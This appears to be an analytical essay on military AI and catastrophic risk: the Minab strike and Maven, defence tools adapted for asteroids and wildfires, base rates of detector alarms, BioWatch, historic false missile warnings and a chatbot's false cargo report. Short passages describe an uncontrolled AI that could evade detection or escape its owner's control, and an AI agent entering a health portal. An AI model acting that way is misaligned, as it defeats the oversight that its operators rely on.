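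David Petraeus, a former CIA director, also said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, with AI helping to select targets, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports.

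These accounts can mostly be reconciled. People left the wrong entry in the database, and there is no evidence that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. The remaining dispute is whether Maven weakened the human checks. Albergotti's article appeared less than three weeks after the strike. The officials who later described the investigation confirmed the bad data, but also said that staff had relied too much on the software.

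As of early December, news outlets had not reported that the Pentagon had released its own findings. In September, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to delay it until after the midterms, while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still under way.

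A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to check that the Minab school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, though its report isn't binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

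Minab shows the difference between the two kinds of test. Maven could have scored well on a test of how quickly it combined data and ranked targets. A fitness-for-purpose test would have entered a few schools still labelled as military sites and measured how many the staff and software together rejected. It would also have tested the staff's belief that Maven checked its own data before anyone's life depended on that belief.

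One strike can't show how often Maven leads people to make mistakes, or whether they would have made fewer without it. But speed makes even a low error rate dangerous. If the school had been the only mistake among 1,000 targets, the error rate would have been 0.1%. A system that warns of a missile launch or a secret virus laboratory could also depend on old records and on staff who trust the software too much, as the false report about a Chinese ship suggests.

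### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that armed forces will adopt AI anyway, so using it against catastrophic risks adds little danger. The Pentagon already has about half a million regular GenAI.mil users, and it wouldn't add much danger if some of them used it to plan for a pandemic.

This works for tools already in use, but less well for new ones. Maas and colleagues point out that armed forces often struggle to adopt new technology, and that accidents can reduce their enthusiasm. Campaigners and governments have also limited some weapons, including blinding lasers and radiological weapons. A country that has bought chatbots for its offices can still decide not to connect AI to its nuclear command system.

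The extra risk therefore depends on what the protective project adds. An army that lends spare computing power to vaccine researchers creates little new danger. If it builds a worldwide sensor network to find secret laboratories, it also gains a tool for finding targets, and rivals may not believe the purpose is peaceful. The promise of preventing a catastrophe could help win funding for the network and excuse weak testing, the pattern Khlaaf and Myers West describe.

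Another reply is that a careful defence programme could raise testing standards for everyone. Khlaaf and Myers West give this some support, accepting that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations and noting that military standards influence civilian ones. Starr's work also shows that people can develop strict safety methods during an arms race. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. Zee News reports that a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg the function had already found some anomalies.

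But Palantir made that change after the deaths, and the Pentagon's strategy encourages officials to waive tests. A programme that raised standards would have to set its permitted error rate before buying a system. Testers independent of the supplier would then have to try the system with the staff and databases it depends on. They would also need to learn from earlier failures, which is difficult while the Minab report remains secret. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days don't begin while the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing.

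## Which defence tools have carried over to other dangers, and why

Engineers and armed forces in the United States have adapted several defence tools to deal with dangers other than war. They have used satellite-tracking cameras to find asteroids, missile-guidance methods to steer a spacecraft into one, missile-warning satellites to spot wildfires, and drone-video software to map fires. All four attempts worked at least partly. Failed attempts leave fewer public records, so we can't tell from these cases how often conversions succeed, but they give a fair idea of what a conversion needs.

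Only the asteroid work concerns a possible catastrophe. An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could cause damage worldwide, whereas a wildfire is a regional disaster.

### Finding asteroids and hitting one

The US Air Force tracks satellites with ground-based telescopes. Astronomers looking for near-Earth asteroids face much the same problem, because both must search large areas of sky quickly for faint moving objects. In the 1990s MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre, was developing more sensitive cameras for the Air Force's telescopes. In 1996 the Air Force paid for a small trial of the technology on asteroids, and this trial grew into the LINEAR project.

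LINEAR's telescope took five pictures of the same patch of sky, about 30 minutes apart. A computer aligned them, removed everything fainter than a fixed threshold and looked for points that had moved along a line. The software marked anything moving faster than 0.3 degrees a day as a possible near-Earth asteroid (Stokes, Evans and colleagues, 2000, *Lincoln Near-Earth Asteroid Program (LINEAR)*). An analyst checked the slower objects, most of which belonged to the main belt between Mars and Jupiter. The software followed fixed rules and was not trained on labelled pictures, so it was automation, not machine learning.

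The conversion took about two years. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *History of LINEAR*, the 1996 trial found 49 unknown asteroids in several months, but only one was near-Earth. In spring 1997 the team had to use an older camera that covered a fifth of the telescope's view. The large camera was back in October, and the team found nine near-Earth objects with it in ten nights. Regular searching began in March 1998. Most of the later improvement came from using the camera at full resolution and from software that planned each night's search and scheduled second looks at promising objects.

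Between March 1998 and September 1999, LINEAR found 239 of the 338 near-Earth asteroids discovered worldwide, or 71%. *Detection and Discovery of Near-Earth Asteroids by the LINEAR Program* (Evans, Shelly and Stokes, 2003) reports that LINEAR's share over its first five years was almost 65%. By September 2011 it had found 2,423 near-Earth objects. Those still undiscovered are smaller and dimmer, so the same equipment gradually became less useful.

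The project also had an unusually forgiving task. Asteroids follow predictable orbits and do nothing to avoid detection. The Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world, was already in place to check LINEAR's reports, and a false alarm required little more than another look on a later night.

Finding an asteroid doesn't protect anyone unless somebody can also deflect it. NASA tested deflection in September 2022 with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide. Controllers couldn't steer the final approach. Johns Hopkins APL, the university laboratory that developed DART's navigation software, puts the delay between sending a command and seeing its effect at 1.5 minutes. At 21,600 km/h, the craft would travel 540 km in that time, more than 3,000 times the asteroid's width.

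DART therefore steered itself for the last four hours with SMART Nav, a set of algorithms that drew on the laboratory's decades of work on guiding missiles. The software grouped bright pixels in the camera's pictures into blobs, found the centre of each blob, and picked out Dimorphos from the larger asteroid it circles. Slides about the planned mission on the website of ESA, the European Space Agency, mention proportional navigation, a standard method for missiles. The craft turns in proportion to how quickly the direction to its target is changing:

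*a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*

Here *a* is the sideways acceleration, *V* is the speed at which the craft approaches the target, *ω* is the rate at which the line between them rotates, and *N* is a constant, usually between three and five. If *ω* is zero, the craft and target are already on a collision course and the craft doesn't need to turn.

SMART Nav also used geometry and fixed rules instead of a trained model. It ran on a processor about as powerful as the one in a PlayStation 1, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *SMART Nav*. DART hit within about 25 metres of the asteroid's centre, and NASA says later analysis confirmed that such an impact can change an asteroid's path.

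The engineers' expertise carried over, but the laboratory couldn't simply copy a missile's software into a spacecraft. Nobody knew what Dimorphos looked like until the first pictures to show its shape arrived, less than two hours before impact. The team prepared by running the software against a wide range of simulated asteroids. The mission took at least six years, since NASA was already planning it in 2016, and NASA still had to pay for a new spacecraft and a rocket.

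### Spotting wildfires with missile-warning satellites

Satellites that detect rockets by their heat can detect fires the same way. The California National Guard, a part-time military force that helps in emergencies, has used such data to look for fires since 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A pilot programme called FireGuard followed in 2019.

Firefly, an algorithm from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, helps National Guard analysts interpret data from satellites, drones and other sensors. The analysts distinguish campfires and burning cars from heat sources that could become dangerous. The FireGuard programme removes details that would reveal what the military satellites can do, then sends firefighters unclassified maps as often as every 15 minutes. It isn't clear from public descriptions whether Firefly uses machine learning. In 2021 people still did some of the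 analysis by hand.

The National Guard Bureau's *FireGuard Program Enhances National Guard Wildfire-fighting* (2022) describes the program's role in Colorado's 2021 Marshall Fire. Strong winds kept crewed aircraft on the ground, and for the first eight hours FireGuard supplied the only maps of this kind, which helped officials evacuate about 35,000 people. Esri (2025), a mapping-software company, reports more than 127,000 maps and analyses covering over 8,872 American fires since 2019. These figures don't show how many of the fires crews would have found just as quickly without the satellites.

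Getting permission has been harder than converting the technology. In its first years, FireGuard depended on temporary Pentagon approvals. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite images of wildfires are saving lives* (2021) reports that one approval was due to expire on 30 September 2021, just as California's most active fire months were beginning. Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said the Pentagon was reluctant because it focuses on fighting wars. FireGuard cost the US Forest Service only about $4.2 million a year, so money was not the main obstacle.

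Congress has since authorised the programme without requiring it. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for FireGuard Program*, the defence secretary "may" use the National Guard to run it. A House bill, summarised by the legislation website Congress Docket, would require the secretary to do so. FireGuard was still operating in May 2026, when Johnson (2026) filmed the commander of its Colorado team explaining the work in *Ep. 19*.

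Fires happen every year, and every Western state has members of Congress who want help with them. A programme against a catastrophe that has never happened would have fewer supporters, and keeping its access to military sensors might be harder.

### Drone video and disaster relief

The clearest attempt to adapt military machine learning to other dangers began in 2018, when the Pentagon opened its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Its director came from Project Maven, which was then using AI to analyse drone video. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Shanahan (2019) told senators that the centre was applying Maven's lessons and reusable tools to wildfires and hurricanes. He also expected this work to produce tools and experience for other military missions.

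Firefighters needed better maps. JAIC (2019) reported that they often received new ones only once or twice a day, and that many were at least eight hours old on arrival. Shanahan said in Roll Call's *Pentagon using artificial intelligence to track wildfires* (2020) that officials still tracked disasters with "acetate and grease pencils in the back of a pickup truck". The Guard already flew drones over fires, but analysts had to spend hours watching the infrared video and clicking around the edge of the fire.

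The centre hired CrowdAI, a start-up, to automate this. *FireNet* (Doshi, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes how annotators labelled about 400,000 video frames with help from state firefighters and the Guard. About 100,000 of the frames showed an active fire. Each clip was 150 frames long, so there were only about 2,700 clips. Because neighbouring frames look much alike, the model had far fewer than 400,000 independent examples.

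FireNet is a neural network that marks the burning or burnt part of each frame. Its developers measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*), the share of the marked area that really is fire, with recall (*R*), the share of the real fire that the model marks:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

A model with 92% precision and 92% recall scores 92. It misses 8% of the fire, and 8% of what it marks isn't fire.

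The developers needed to process more than 15 frames a second for live video, but their basic model, which scored 94, handled only five. A smaller version handled 22 frames a second but scored only 86. The developers then gave the smaller model its own predictions from a few earlier frames as extra input, which raised its score to 92 at 20 frames a second. The Guard used this version.

Freethink's *Predator drones are using AI to create faster fire maps*, citing WIRED, reports that FireNet could produce a map in 30 minutes or less, down from three to six hours. The Guard began using FireNet in 2019, about a year after JAIC hired CrowdAI. Congress took disaster response away from JAIC in 2020, according to CrowdAI's *Automated Wildfire Mapping* (2022), but the Guard and the state fire agency kept using the software through the 2021 fire season.

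Meanwhile the Pentagon kept expanding Maven for war. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that Maven helped US forces strike ten times as many targets on the first day of the Iran war as they could have without it. Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that the January AI strategy builds on seven years of lessons from Maven. The aims he listed were to defend the homeland, deter China, strengthen alliances and support the defence industry. Disaster relief might fit under defending the homeland, but he didn't mention it.

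JAIC also worked on floods. Its *DoD AI in Disaster Response Demonstrates Progress, Promise for Future* (2019) describes software to find flooded land, grade damage to buildings and look for blocked roads. The Indiana National Guard tested an early version of the damage-assessment screen, but JAIC published no accuracy figures with the announcement.

A later test shows how hard it can be to judge damage from above. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) compared two models on hospitals and dialysis centres after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. One came from Microsoft, the University of California, Berkeley, the satellite company Planet Labs and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Its developers first trained it on xBD, a collection of satellite pictures with a damage label for each building,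 then adjusted it with labelled pictures of the earthquake area.

Seven of the 38 facilities had serious damage. The model found the three hospitals among them but missed the four dialysis centres. It also wrongly marked two of the 31 undamaged facilities as damaged. The researchers had judged the hospitals from satellite pictures, whereas a Turkish medical institute reported on the dialysis centres from the ground. The model may therefore have succeeded only where damage was visible from above. Seven damaged buildings are too few to settle this, and the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%.

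### Conditions for carrying a tool over

The fire projects and LINEAR reused existing sensors and took one or two years to become useful, while DART needed a new spacecraft and took at least six. FireNet is the only one of the four main cases that certainly used machine learning. The asteroid projects, which dealt with the largest danger, used simpler software, so they are better evidence for adapting defence technology in general than for adapting defence AI.

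Five conditions help explain why these projects worked. The table gives rough judgements of how well each condition holds for an engineered pandemic, an accidental nuclear launch and an uncontrolled AI.

| Condition | In the four cases | Engineered pandemic | Accidental nuclear launch | Uncontrolled AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The danger gives off the kind of signal the tool detects | Rockets and fires both give off heat | Not met: cameras and radar can't see a virus | Met: satellites already look for launches | Partly met: cyber defenders already monitor networks |
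| Developers have plenty of labelled examples | FireNet used 400,000 frames; LINEAR and DART could use the laws of motion instead | Not met: natural outbreaks are only a rough substitute | Partly met: there are many test launches but few recorded false alarms | Not met: there have been only a few incidents |
| The target is clear | A moving dot or a burning hillside | Not met: the pathogen could be new | Partly met: a launch is clear but its cause isn't | Not met: harmful activity can resemble permitted work |
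| No adversary adapts | Asteroids and fires don't hide | Not met if someone releases it on purpose | Partly met: an accident doesn't hide, but a hacker could imitate one | Not met: the AI itself may avoid detection |
| Someone has authority to act | Fire chiefs can order crews to a fire | Partly met: health ministries can act, but only within their own countries | Met, but leaders have only minutes | Partly met: a company can stop its own computers but not copies elsewhere |

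Defence tools carry over best to accidental launches because the warning systems are already designed to detect launches and need no conversion. But satellites can't detect whether a launch was a mistake. If country B fires one missile by accident, country A's leaders still need B's leaders to tell them what happened, and they have to decide whether to believe it.

Of these dangers, pandemics are the worst fit for existing defence tools. Armed forces have biological sensors, though false alarms are a serious problem, and military medical research could help with vaccines. But neither involves simply pointing a surveillance satellite at a new target. The parts of Maven that combine reports from many sources might be more useful, because health officials also have to connect scattered evidence. Hospitals and laboratories would have to supply the reports, since few of their records are in military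 databases.

The cyber tools carry over only partly to an uncontrolled AI. When the OpenAI agent got into the Australian health portal, defenders could have looked for unusual access without knowing whether a person or an AI was responsible. Deciding whether a system has escaped its owner's control is a different task, and the agent may have a valid password. Generous and colleagues describe uncontrolled AI as a "blind spot" in defence planning, which focuses on human enemies.

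Some missing conditions are easier to supply than others. A legislature may need only months to give someone authority to act, if enough members want to. Developers can sometimes replace missing examples with simulations, as the DART team did, though this works much better for an asteroid's motion than for an unknown virus's behaviour. A missing signal usually requires a new sensor. An adversary who adapts is even harder to deal with, because each improvement in detection gives them a reason to try something else.

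### Whether general-purpose models close the gap

If general-purpose models could do FireNet's kind of work well without special training, defence bodies could adapt their tools to new dangers much faster, because they wouldn't have to collect hundreds of thousands of labelled frames for each one.

Recent work on disaster damage offers a fairly direct test, because JAIC tried to automate the same kind of task in 2019. In *GeBDA* (2026), researchers gave Gemma, an open general-purpose model, satellite pictures from before and after a disaster, along with a written instruction. Gemma wrote out each building's position and damage grade as ordinary text, so the researchers didn't have to design a special network for the task. They call the first results promising but preliminary.

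Emergency managers need to know more than how badly buildings are damaged. A manager with one rescue team, for example, needs to know which of two damaged buildings is the hospital. *DisasterInsight* (2026) presents more than 134,000 test items across 15 types of task. General models and models for satellite imagery both did better on visible damage than on working out a building's purpose, counting buildings or writing reports that the pictures supported.

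The type of disaster matters too. In *From Pixels to Semantics* (2026), models from the Qwen and Gemma families did worse at describing pictures of Hurricane Matthew than pictures of a tornado in Moore, Oklahoma. The researchers scored the descriptions with an automatic measure of how well text matches a picture and had other AI models grade them. Neither method is as good as checking the buildings, but the gap suggests that success in one disaster doesn't guarantee success in another.

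*Decoding the Disaster* (2026) compares models with human experts more directly, using photographs from the public. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the reference grades for overall damage severity 74% of the time. Its weighted kappa was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. This measure discounts chance agreement and penalises large mistakes more than small ones. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open model, matched 71% of the grades and had a kappa of 0.63. The figures for agreement between two experts grading damage were about 0.95 and 0.96. The reference grades came from Google's Gemini, and experts checked only a fifth of them, so the comparison isn't fully independent. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better than GPT-4o.

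General-purpose models therefore help most with the shortage of labelled examples. They may also help with unclear targets, because an analyst can ask a model to look for anything unusual in a set of reports without first defining every possible threat. But a better model couldn't reliably find the damaged Turkish dialysis centres if the damage was indoors, because the satellite pictures wouldn't show it. In a pandemic, data would be missing in the same way if a clinic never tested its patients.

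A better model also doesn't give anyone authority or equipment. FireGuard needed the Pentagon's approval however well its software worked, and firefighters still had to drive to the fire. Armed forces can also struggle to run the best models. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues found little ability to use them for a broad range of important defence work, mainly because of a shortage of computing infrastructure and slow policy and purchasing rules. GenAI.mil has since helped mainly with unclassified work.

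The new models could make the adversary condition worse. A person who wants to release a virus may be able to use a similar model to look for gaps in the defences, a problem that asteroid defence doesn't have. If the danger is an uncontrolled AI, it could come from the defenders' own model.

General-purpose models are also harder to test. LINEAR's staff could change a threshold and see exactly what the software did differently, and DART's engineers could run thousands of simulated approaches before launch. A small change in instructions can change a general-purpose model's response, and nobody can try every request staff might make in a crisis. An agency could reduce this problem by using the general-purpose model to sort reports or help build a narrow detector, then testing the detector separately before relying on its alarms.

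## Whether defence systems could detect a catastrophe early enough

A detector can do very well in tests and still give mostly false alarms when people use it to look for something very rare, such as an engineered virus, a nuclear attack or smuggled weapon parts. A useful alarm also has to come early enough for someone to act.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a million shipments pass through a port and ten of them contain something dangerous. The base rate, here the share of shipments that are dangerous, is one in 100,000. X-ray software flags 99% of the dangerous shipments and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Inspectors then check the flagged shipments again, keeping 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

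| | Dangerous shipments | Harmless shipments | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any check | 10 | 999,990 | |
| Flagged by the X-ray software | About 10 | About 1,000 | About 1% |
| Still flagged after the second check | About 9 | About 10 | About 48% |

The X-ray software makes very few mistakes, but it has almost a million chances to make one. The general formula is

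*P* = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *P* is the chance that an alarm is real, *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of dangerous shipments the software catches and *f* is the share of harmless ones it flags. Raising *s* from 99% to 100% would make almost no difference to *P*. To make half the alarms real without a second check, the developers would have to reduce *f* to about one in 100,000, and scan about 300,000 harmless shipments without a false alarm to be 95% sure of it.

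How good a detector has to be depends on what people do when it goes off. An alarm with a 1% chance of being real can still be valuable if inspectors use it to open about 1,000 containers instead of a million, because each false alarm takes only an hour or two to check. The same alarm would be far too weak to justify attacking a ship.

### Why the second check has to be independent

The second check raises the figure from 1% to 48% only if its mistakes are independent of the software's, meaning it is no more likely to flag a harmless shipment that the software has flagged than any other harmless shipment.

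Suppose the X-ray software compares each picture with the contents listed on the customs form. If a clerk types the wrong product code for a harmless pump, the software flags it because the picture doesn't match the form. If the second check is a program that reads the same form, the same error may cause it to flag the pump too, because the importer has never traded in the product listed.

The next table shows what happens if the second check repeats every false alarm that has a shared cause and works as before on the rest.

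| False alarms with a shared cause | False alarms left after both checks | Share of remaining alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 48% |
| 1% | 20 | 32% |
| 10% | 109 | 8% |
| 90% | 901 | 1% |

When the two systems share 90% of their errors, the second check is almost useless, even though a report that both systems agreed would be true. Opening the container would be a much better check because it doesn't rely on the form. Asking another AI model to read the form might not be much better, since models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes.

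Extra checks also miss some real cases. With a third independent check as good as the second, about 99% of the remaining alarms would be real, but the three checks together would have missed about one dangerous shipment in ten. The same arithmetic applies to monitors looking for a few hidden AI projects among thousands of ordinary data centres.

### BioWatch and its planned successors

The United States has monitored the air in its cities for biological weapons since 2003. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the programme, BioWatch, after anthrax spores sent through the post in 2001 infected 22 people, five of whom died. BioWatch is a civilian programme that relies on air filters and laboratory tests. DHS has tried to replace it with a system that uses machine learning, and has worked with the Pentagon on the technology.

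*Biodefense* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how BioWatch works. About 600 collectors, mostly outdoors, draw air through filters for 24 hours. Staff then take up to four hours to bring a filter to a laboratory, where technicians need up to eight hours to test it. They use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. A result therefore comes 12 to 36 hours after a collector first captures the agent.

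For anthrax, a BioWatch warning could come early enough, because people usually fall ill some days after breathing in the spores, and antibiotics work best if started before then. It is more doubtful that BioWatch would detect the attack at all.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021) found BioWatch collectors in only 22 of the 50 states. They could detect six of the 14 agents that a 2017 assessment had listed as threats. Over about 21 months, crews also missed 906 samples because collectors had lost power, sometimes after coming unplugged. 600 collectors should have produced about 387,000 samples in that time, so the power failures affected only about one in 400, a much smaller gap than those left by the missing states and agents.

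Nobody knows how well BioWatch detects the agents it does look for (*s* in the formula). DHS officials said it could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that DHS had never set the technical requirements needed to test that claim. Testers can't release live anthrax in a city, so they had used harmless substitutes and sealed chambers. GAO recommended that DHS establish what the system could do before upgrading it, and later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

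GAO reports that BioWatch has raised false alarms over harmless bacteria that live naturally in soil or air and are related to the ones it looks for. If a relative carries the stretch of DNA that the test copies, repeating the test will give the same wrong result. An independent check would mean testing other parts of the DNA, growing the organism in a laboratory or asking hospitals whether anyone was ill. A network of 600 collectors, each with one filter tested a day, would produce about 22 false alarms a year even if technicians wrongly raised the alarm over only one filter in 10,000.

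DHS has tried three times to build something faster or better:

| Programme | Aim | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BioWatch Gen-3 | A "laboratory-in-a-box" that would test the air every four to six hours | DHS cancelled it in 2014 because the benefits did not clearly justify the cost |
| Biodetection Technology Enhancement | Adding existing technology to BioWatch | DHS cancelled it in 2018, partly because the sensors gave too many false alarms |
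| Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21) | Networked sensors and machine learning | DHS put it on hold |

BD21 matters most for AI. Its sensors shine ultraviolet light on particles in the air and measure how they glow. Pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can glow like a dangerous agent, so the sensors alone give frequent false alarms. In BD21, they would send their readings to an anomaly-detection algorithm, which would learn what the air in a particular place is normally like, combine the readings with weather data, and raise an alert when something looked unusual. Staff would then test the air on the spot and send samples to a laboratory. Defense Daily gives BD21's target as four to nine hours from sample to result.

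An algorithm for detecting biological attacks in a city could learn that pollen rises every spring, which would remove some false alarms. But if spores and diesel exhaust produce the same glow, the algorithm receives the same readings for both. Weather data helps because it comes from different instruments. When the US Government Accountability Office examined plans for such an algorithm in 2021, nobody had developed or used one for this purpose, and officials did not yet know whether it would reduce false alarms.

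Defence systems have not been shown to detect a catastrophe early enough. *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*, in Defense Daily, reports that the US Department of Homeland Security stopped work on BD21, the planned replacement for its BioWatch system for detecting airborne biological attacks, until it had assessed the capabilities it needed. In April 2026 BioWatch still depended on 24-hour filters and laboratory PCR, according to the department's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, a call for cities to apply for funding. In June the Congressional Research Service (2026) described a reorganisation that eliminated the office responsible for the programme and moved parts of it to the federal disaster agency, FEMA.

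An alarm also has to reach people who know what to do. Until 2018 DHS ran regular full-scale BioWatch exercises, which showed that some laboratories had no backup staff and that some key officials were left out of the meetings to declare a possible attack. DHS then left local authorities to run their own exercises.

BioWatch would do little against the most worrying type of pandemic. An attacker with a highly contagious virus could infect a few travellers without releasing a cloud for the collectors to sample. Even if the collectors did pick up the virus, the laboratories would have no test for it if it was new.

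### Watches and rings that predict infection

The Pentagon has also used wearable devices to look for signs of infection. From June 2020 to April 2021, 9,381 of its staff wore Garmin watches or Oura rings, which record measurements such as heart rate. A machine-learning model used the readings to estimate each person's risk of having COVID-19. There were 491 confirmed cases. According to the scientists who ran the trial, the risk scores rose an average of 2.3 days, and sometimes as much as six days, before people took a diagnostic test.

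A two-day head start is useful when people can infect others before they feel ill, but the model was only moderately accurate. Its AUC was 0.82, which means it would score a randomly chosen infected person higher than a randomly chosen uninfected person 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A model with that score might, for example, flag 60% of infected people and 15% of healthy ones. If 20 people on a base of 10,000 were recently infected, the model would flag 12 of them and about 1,500 healthy people, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. That could still be acceptable for COVID-19, because a cheap test can show which of the flagged people are healthy. But a commander who confined everyone flagged to quarters would lose about 15% of the workforce to isolate 12 infected people.

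If the infection is unknown, no such test exists, but the devices could still show that something unusual is happening to a whole group. Suppose 200 people on the same base catch a new virus. The model would flag about 90 more people than usual. That rise would stand out if healthy people set off alarms independently, since the daily total would then normally vary by about 36 either way. But a heatwave, a round of vaccinations or a public holiday can affect hundreds of people's heart rates at once, so an officer would need other evidence, such as blood samples from the people flagged, to find out whether the cause was a virus.

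### How quickly public health systems notice an outbreak

Most outbreaks are discovered when a doctor notices unusual patients, a laboratory tests them and a health authority connects the cases. Cities also test sewage, which contains traces of viruses even from people who haven't seen a doctor. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention says results are available about five to seven days after a toilet is flushed.

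That delay is only part of the time lost, because a virus shows up in a sample only after enough people are infected. For example, a virus whose cases double every three days takes 30 days to grow from one case to about 1,000. If a city's sewage test can first detect it at that point, about 5,000 people will be infected by the end of the week the laboratory needs. If AI and faster transport cut that week to a day, the result would come when about 1,300 people were infected. Making the test ten times more sensitive would help even more, because it would find the virus ten days earlier, when only 100 people had it.

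Early detection also depends on what laboratories test for. Most routine sewage tests use PCR to search for a set list of pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads a sample of all the genetic material present, so it could reveal a virus nobody had thought to look for, but it costs more and most of what it reads is harmless. AI is well suited to comparing the fragments with known viruses and flagging suspicious ones. However, sewage contains huge numbers of unfamiliar microbes and dangerous new viruses are extremely rare, so most alerts would probably be false alarms. A biologist would have to confirm any finding, preferably with a fresh sample, because checking the same data with a second program would not rule out contamination in the original sample.

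Known viruses can also go undetected for months. Genetic evidence suggests that H5N1 bird flu got into American dairy cattle in late 2023 or early 2024. Officials confirmed it on 25 March 2024, after vets investigated cows that were giving less milk. Laboratories already had tests for H5N1, but few people had thought to use them on cows.

One well-known early warning from AI came on 31 December 2019, when BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports in many languages, alerted its clients to a group of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The software spread the news quickly, but doctors in Wuhan had already noticed the patients and local reports had appeared. If the doctors had missed the outbreak or kept quiet, the software would have had nothing to scan. An intelligence agency might do better by intercepting private messages, but it would still usually need somebody in a hospital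 or laboratory to notice something first.

### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1983

Missile warning allows less time to respond, and real attacks are rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system gives one serious false alarm every ten years and that a real attack comes once in a thousand years. Then about one alarm in a hundred is real. In a severe crisis, when an attack might be a hundred times more likely, the same alarm has an even chance of being real. Officers would be right to take it more seriously, but they would also be much more likely to start a war if the alarm came from a software fault.

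On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Screens at the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US bomber force also showed the attack, but they were receiving the same data and so could not independently confirm it. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and worked out within minutes that the alarm was false, but American fighters had already taken off.

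During the 1979 false alarm, an AI system could have compared what the screens showed with the original sensor readings, and perhaps noticed that the attack closely matched an exercise script. Ordinary software could also have made the first comparison. Keeping exercises off the live system was simpler still, and the US military later moved its testing to a separate site. An AI system that received only the processed data would probably have reported a massive attack too.

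The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was hard to recognise. Just after midnight, a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars hadn't detected anything, but at first that was weak evidence because missiles would still have been below their horizon. Investigators concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which resembled rocket exhaust.

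Modern image analysis might well have helped Petrov. A rocket moves and changes brightness as its stages burn, while sunlight on a cloud behaves differently, and a model trained on enough examples of both could learn to tell them apart. Getting the right examples would have been difficult, because the engineers hadn't foreseen this particular alignment of sun, cloud and satellite and would probably have left it out of the training data. A model can be very confident and still be wrong about something unlike anything in its training data.

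Petrov's best argument that the warning was false came from his idea of how a nuclear war would begin, which five missiles didn't fit, rather than from the warning system's data. A general-purpose model could produce the same argument, but it could also produce one that the five missiles were aimed at Soviet leaders to stop them from ordering a reply. Nobody has data from real nuclear attacks to test either argument. Letting software order a launch would be more dangerous, but even a model that only gave advice could have made Petrov's decision harder by producing a persuasive case for the wrong argument.

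A satellite in a different orbit would have been a more reliable second check, because a reflection that looks like a rocket from one angle usually doesn't from another. The Soviet Union later began comparing data from satellites in different orbits. AI could speed up this comparison, but it would still require a second satellite.

### The Chinese ship and the chatbot

Nuclear smuggling gives officials more time than a missile launch does. Detectors at ports can pick up radiation from some smuggled material, although ceramic tiles and cat litter also set them off. But many parts for a weapons programme, such as pumps and valves, aren't radioactive and have ordinary industrial uses. To find those, analysts have to read cargo records and intercepted messages, the kind of work they now give to chatbots.

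In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) of CNN described how a chatbot's error nearly had serious consequences during the war with Iran. In spring 2026, an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees US special forces, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst had a report prepared and sent it out, and the military began planning to stop the ship.

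Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four sources told CNN the US military moved to intercept a Chinese ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage.

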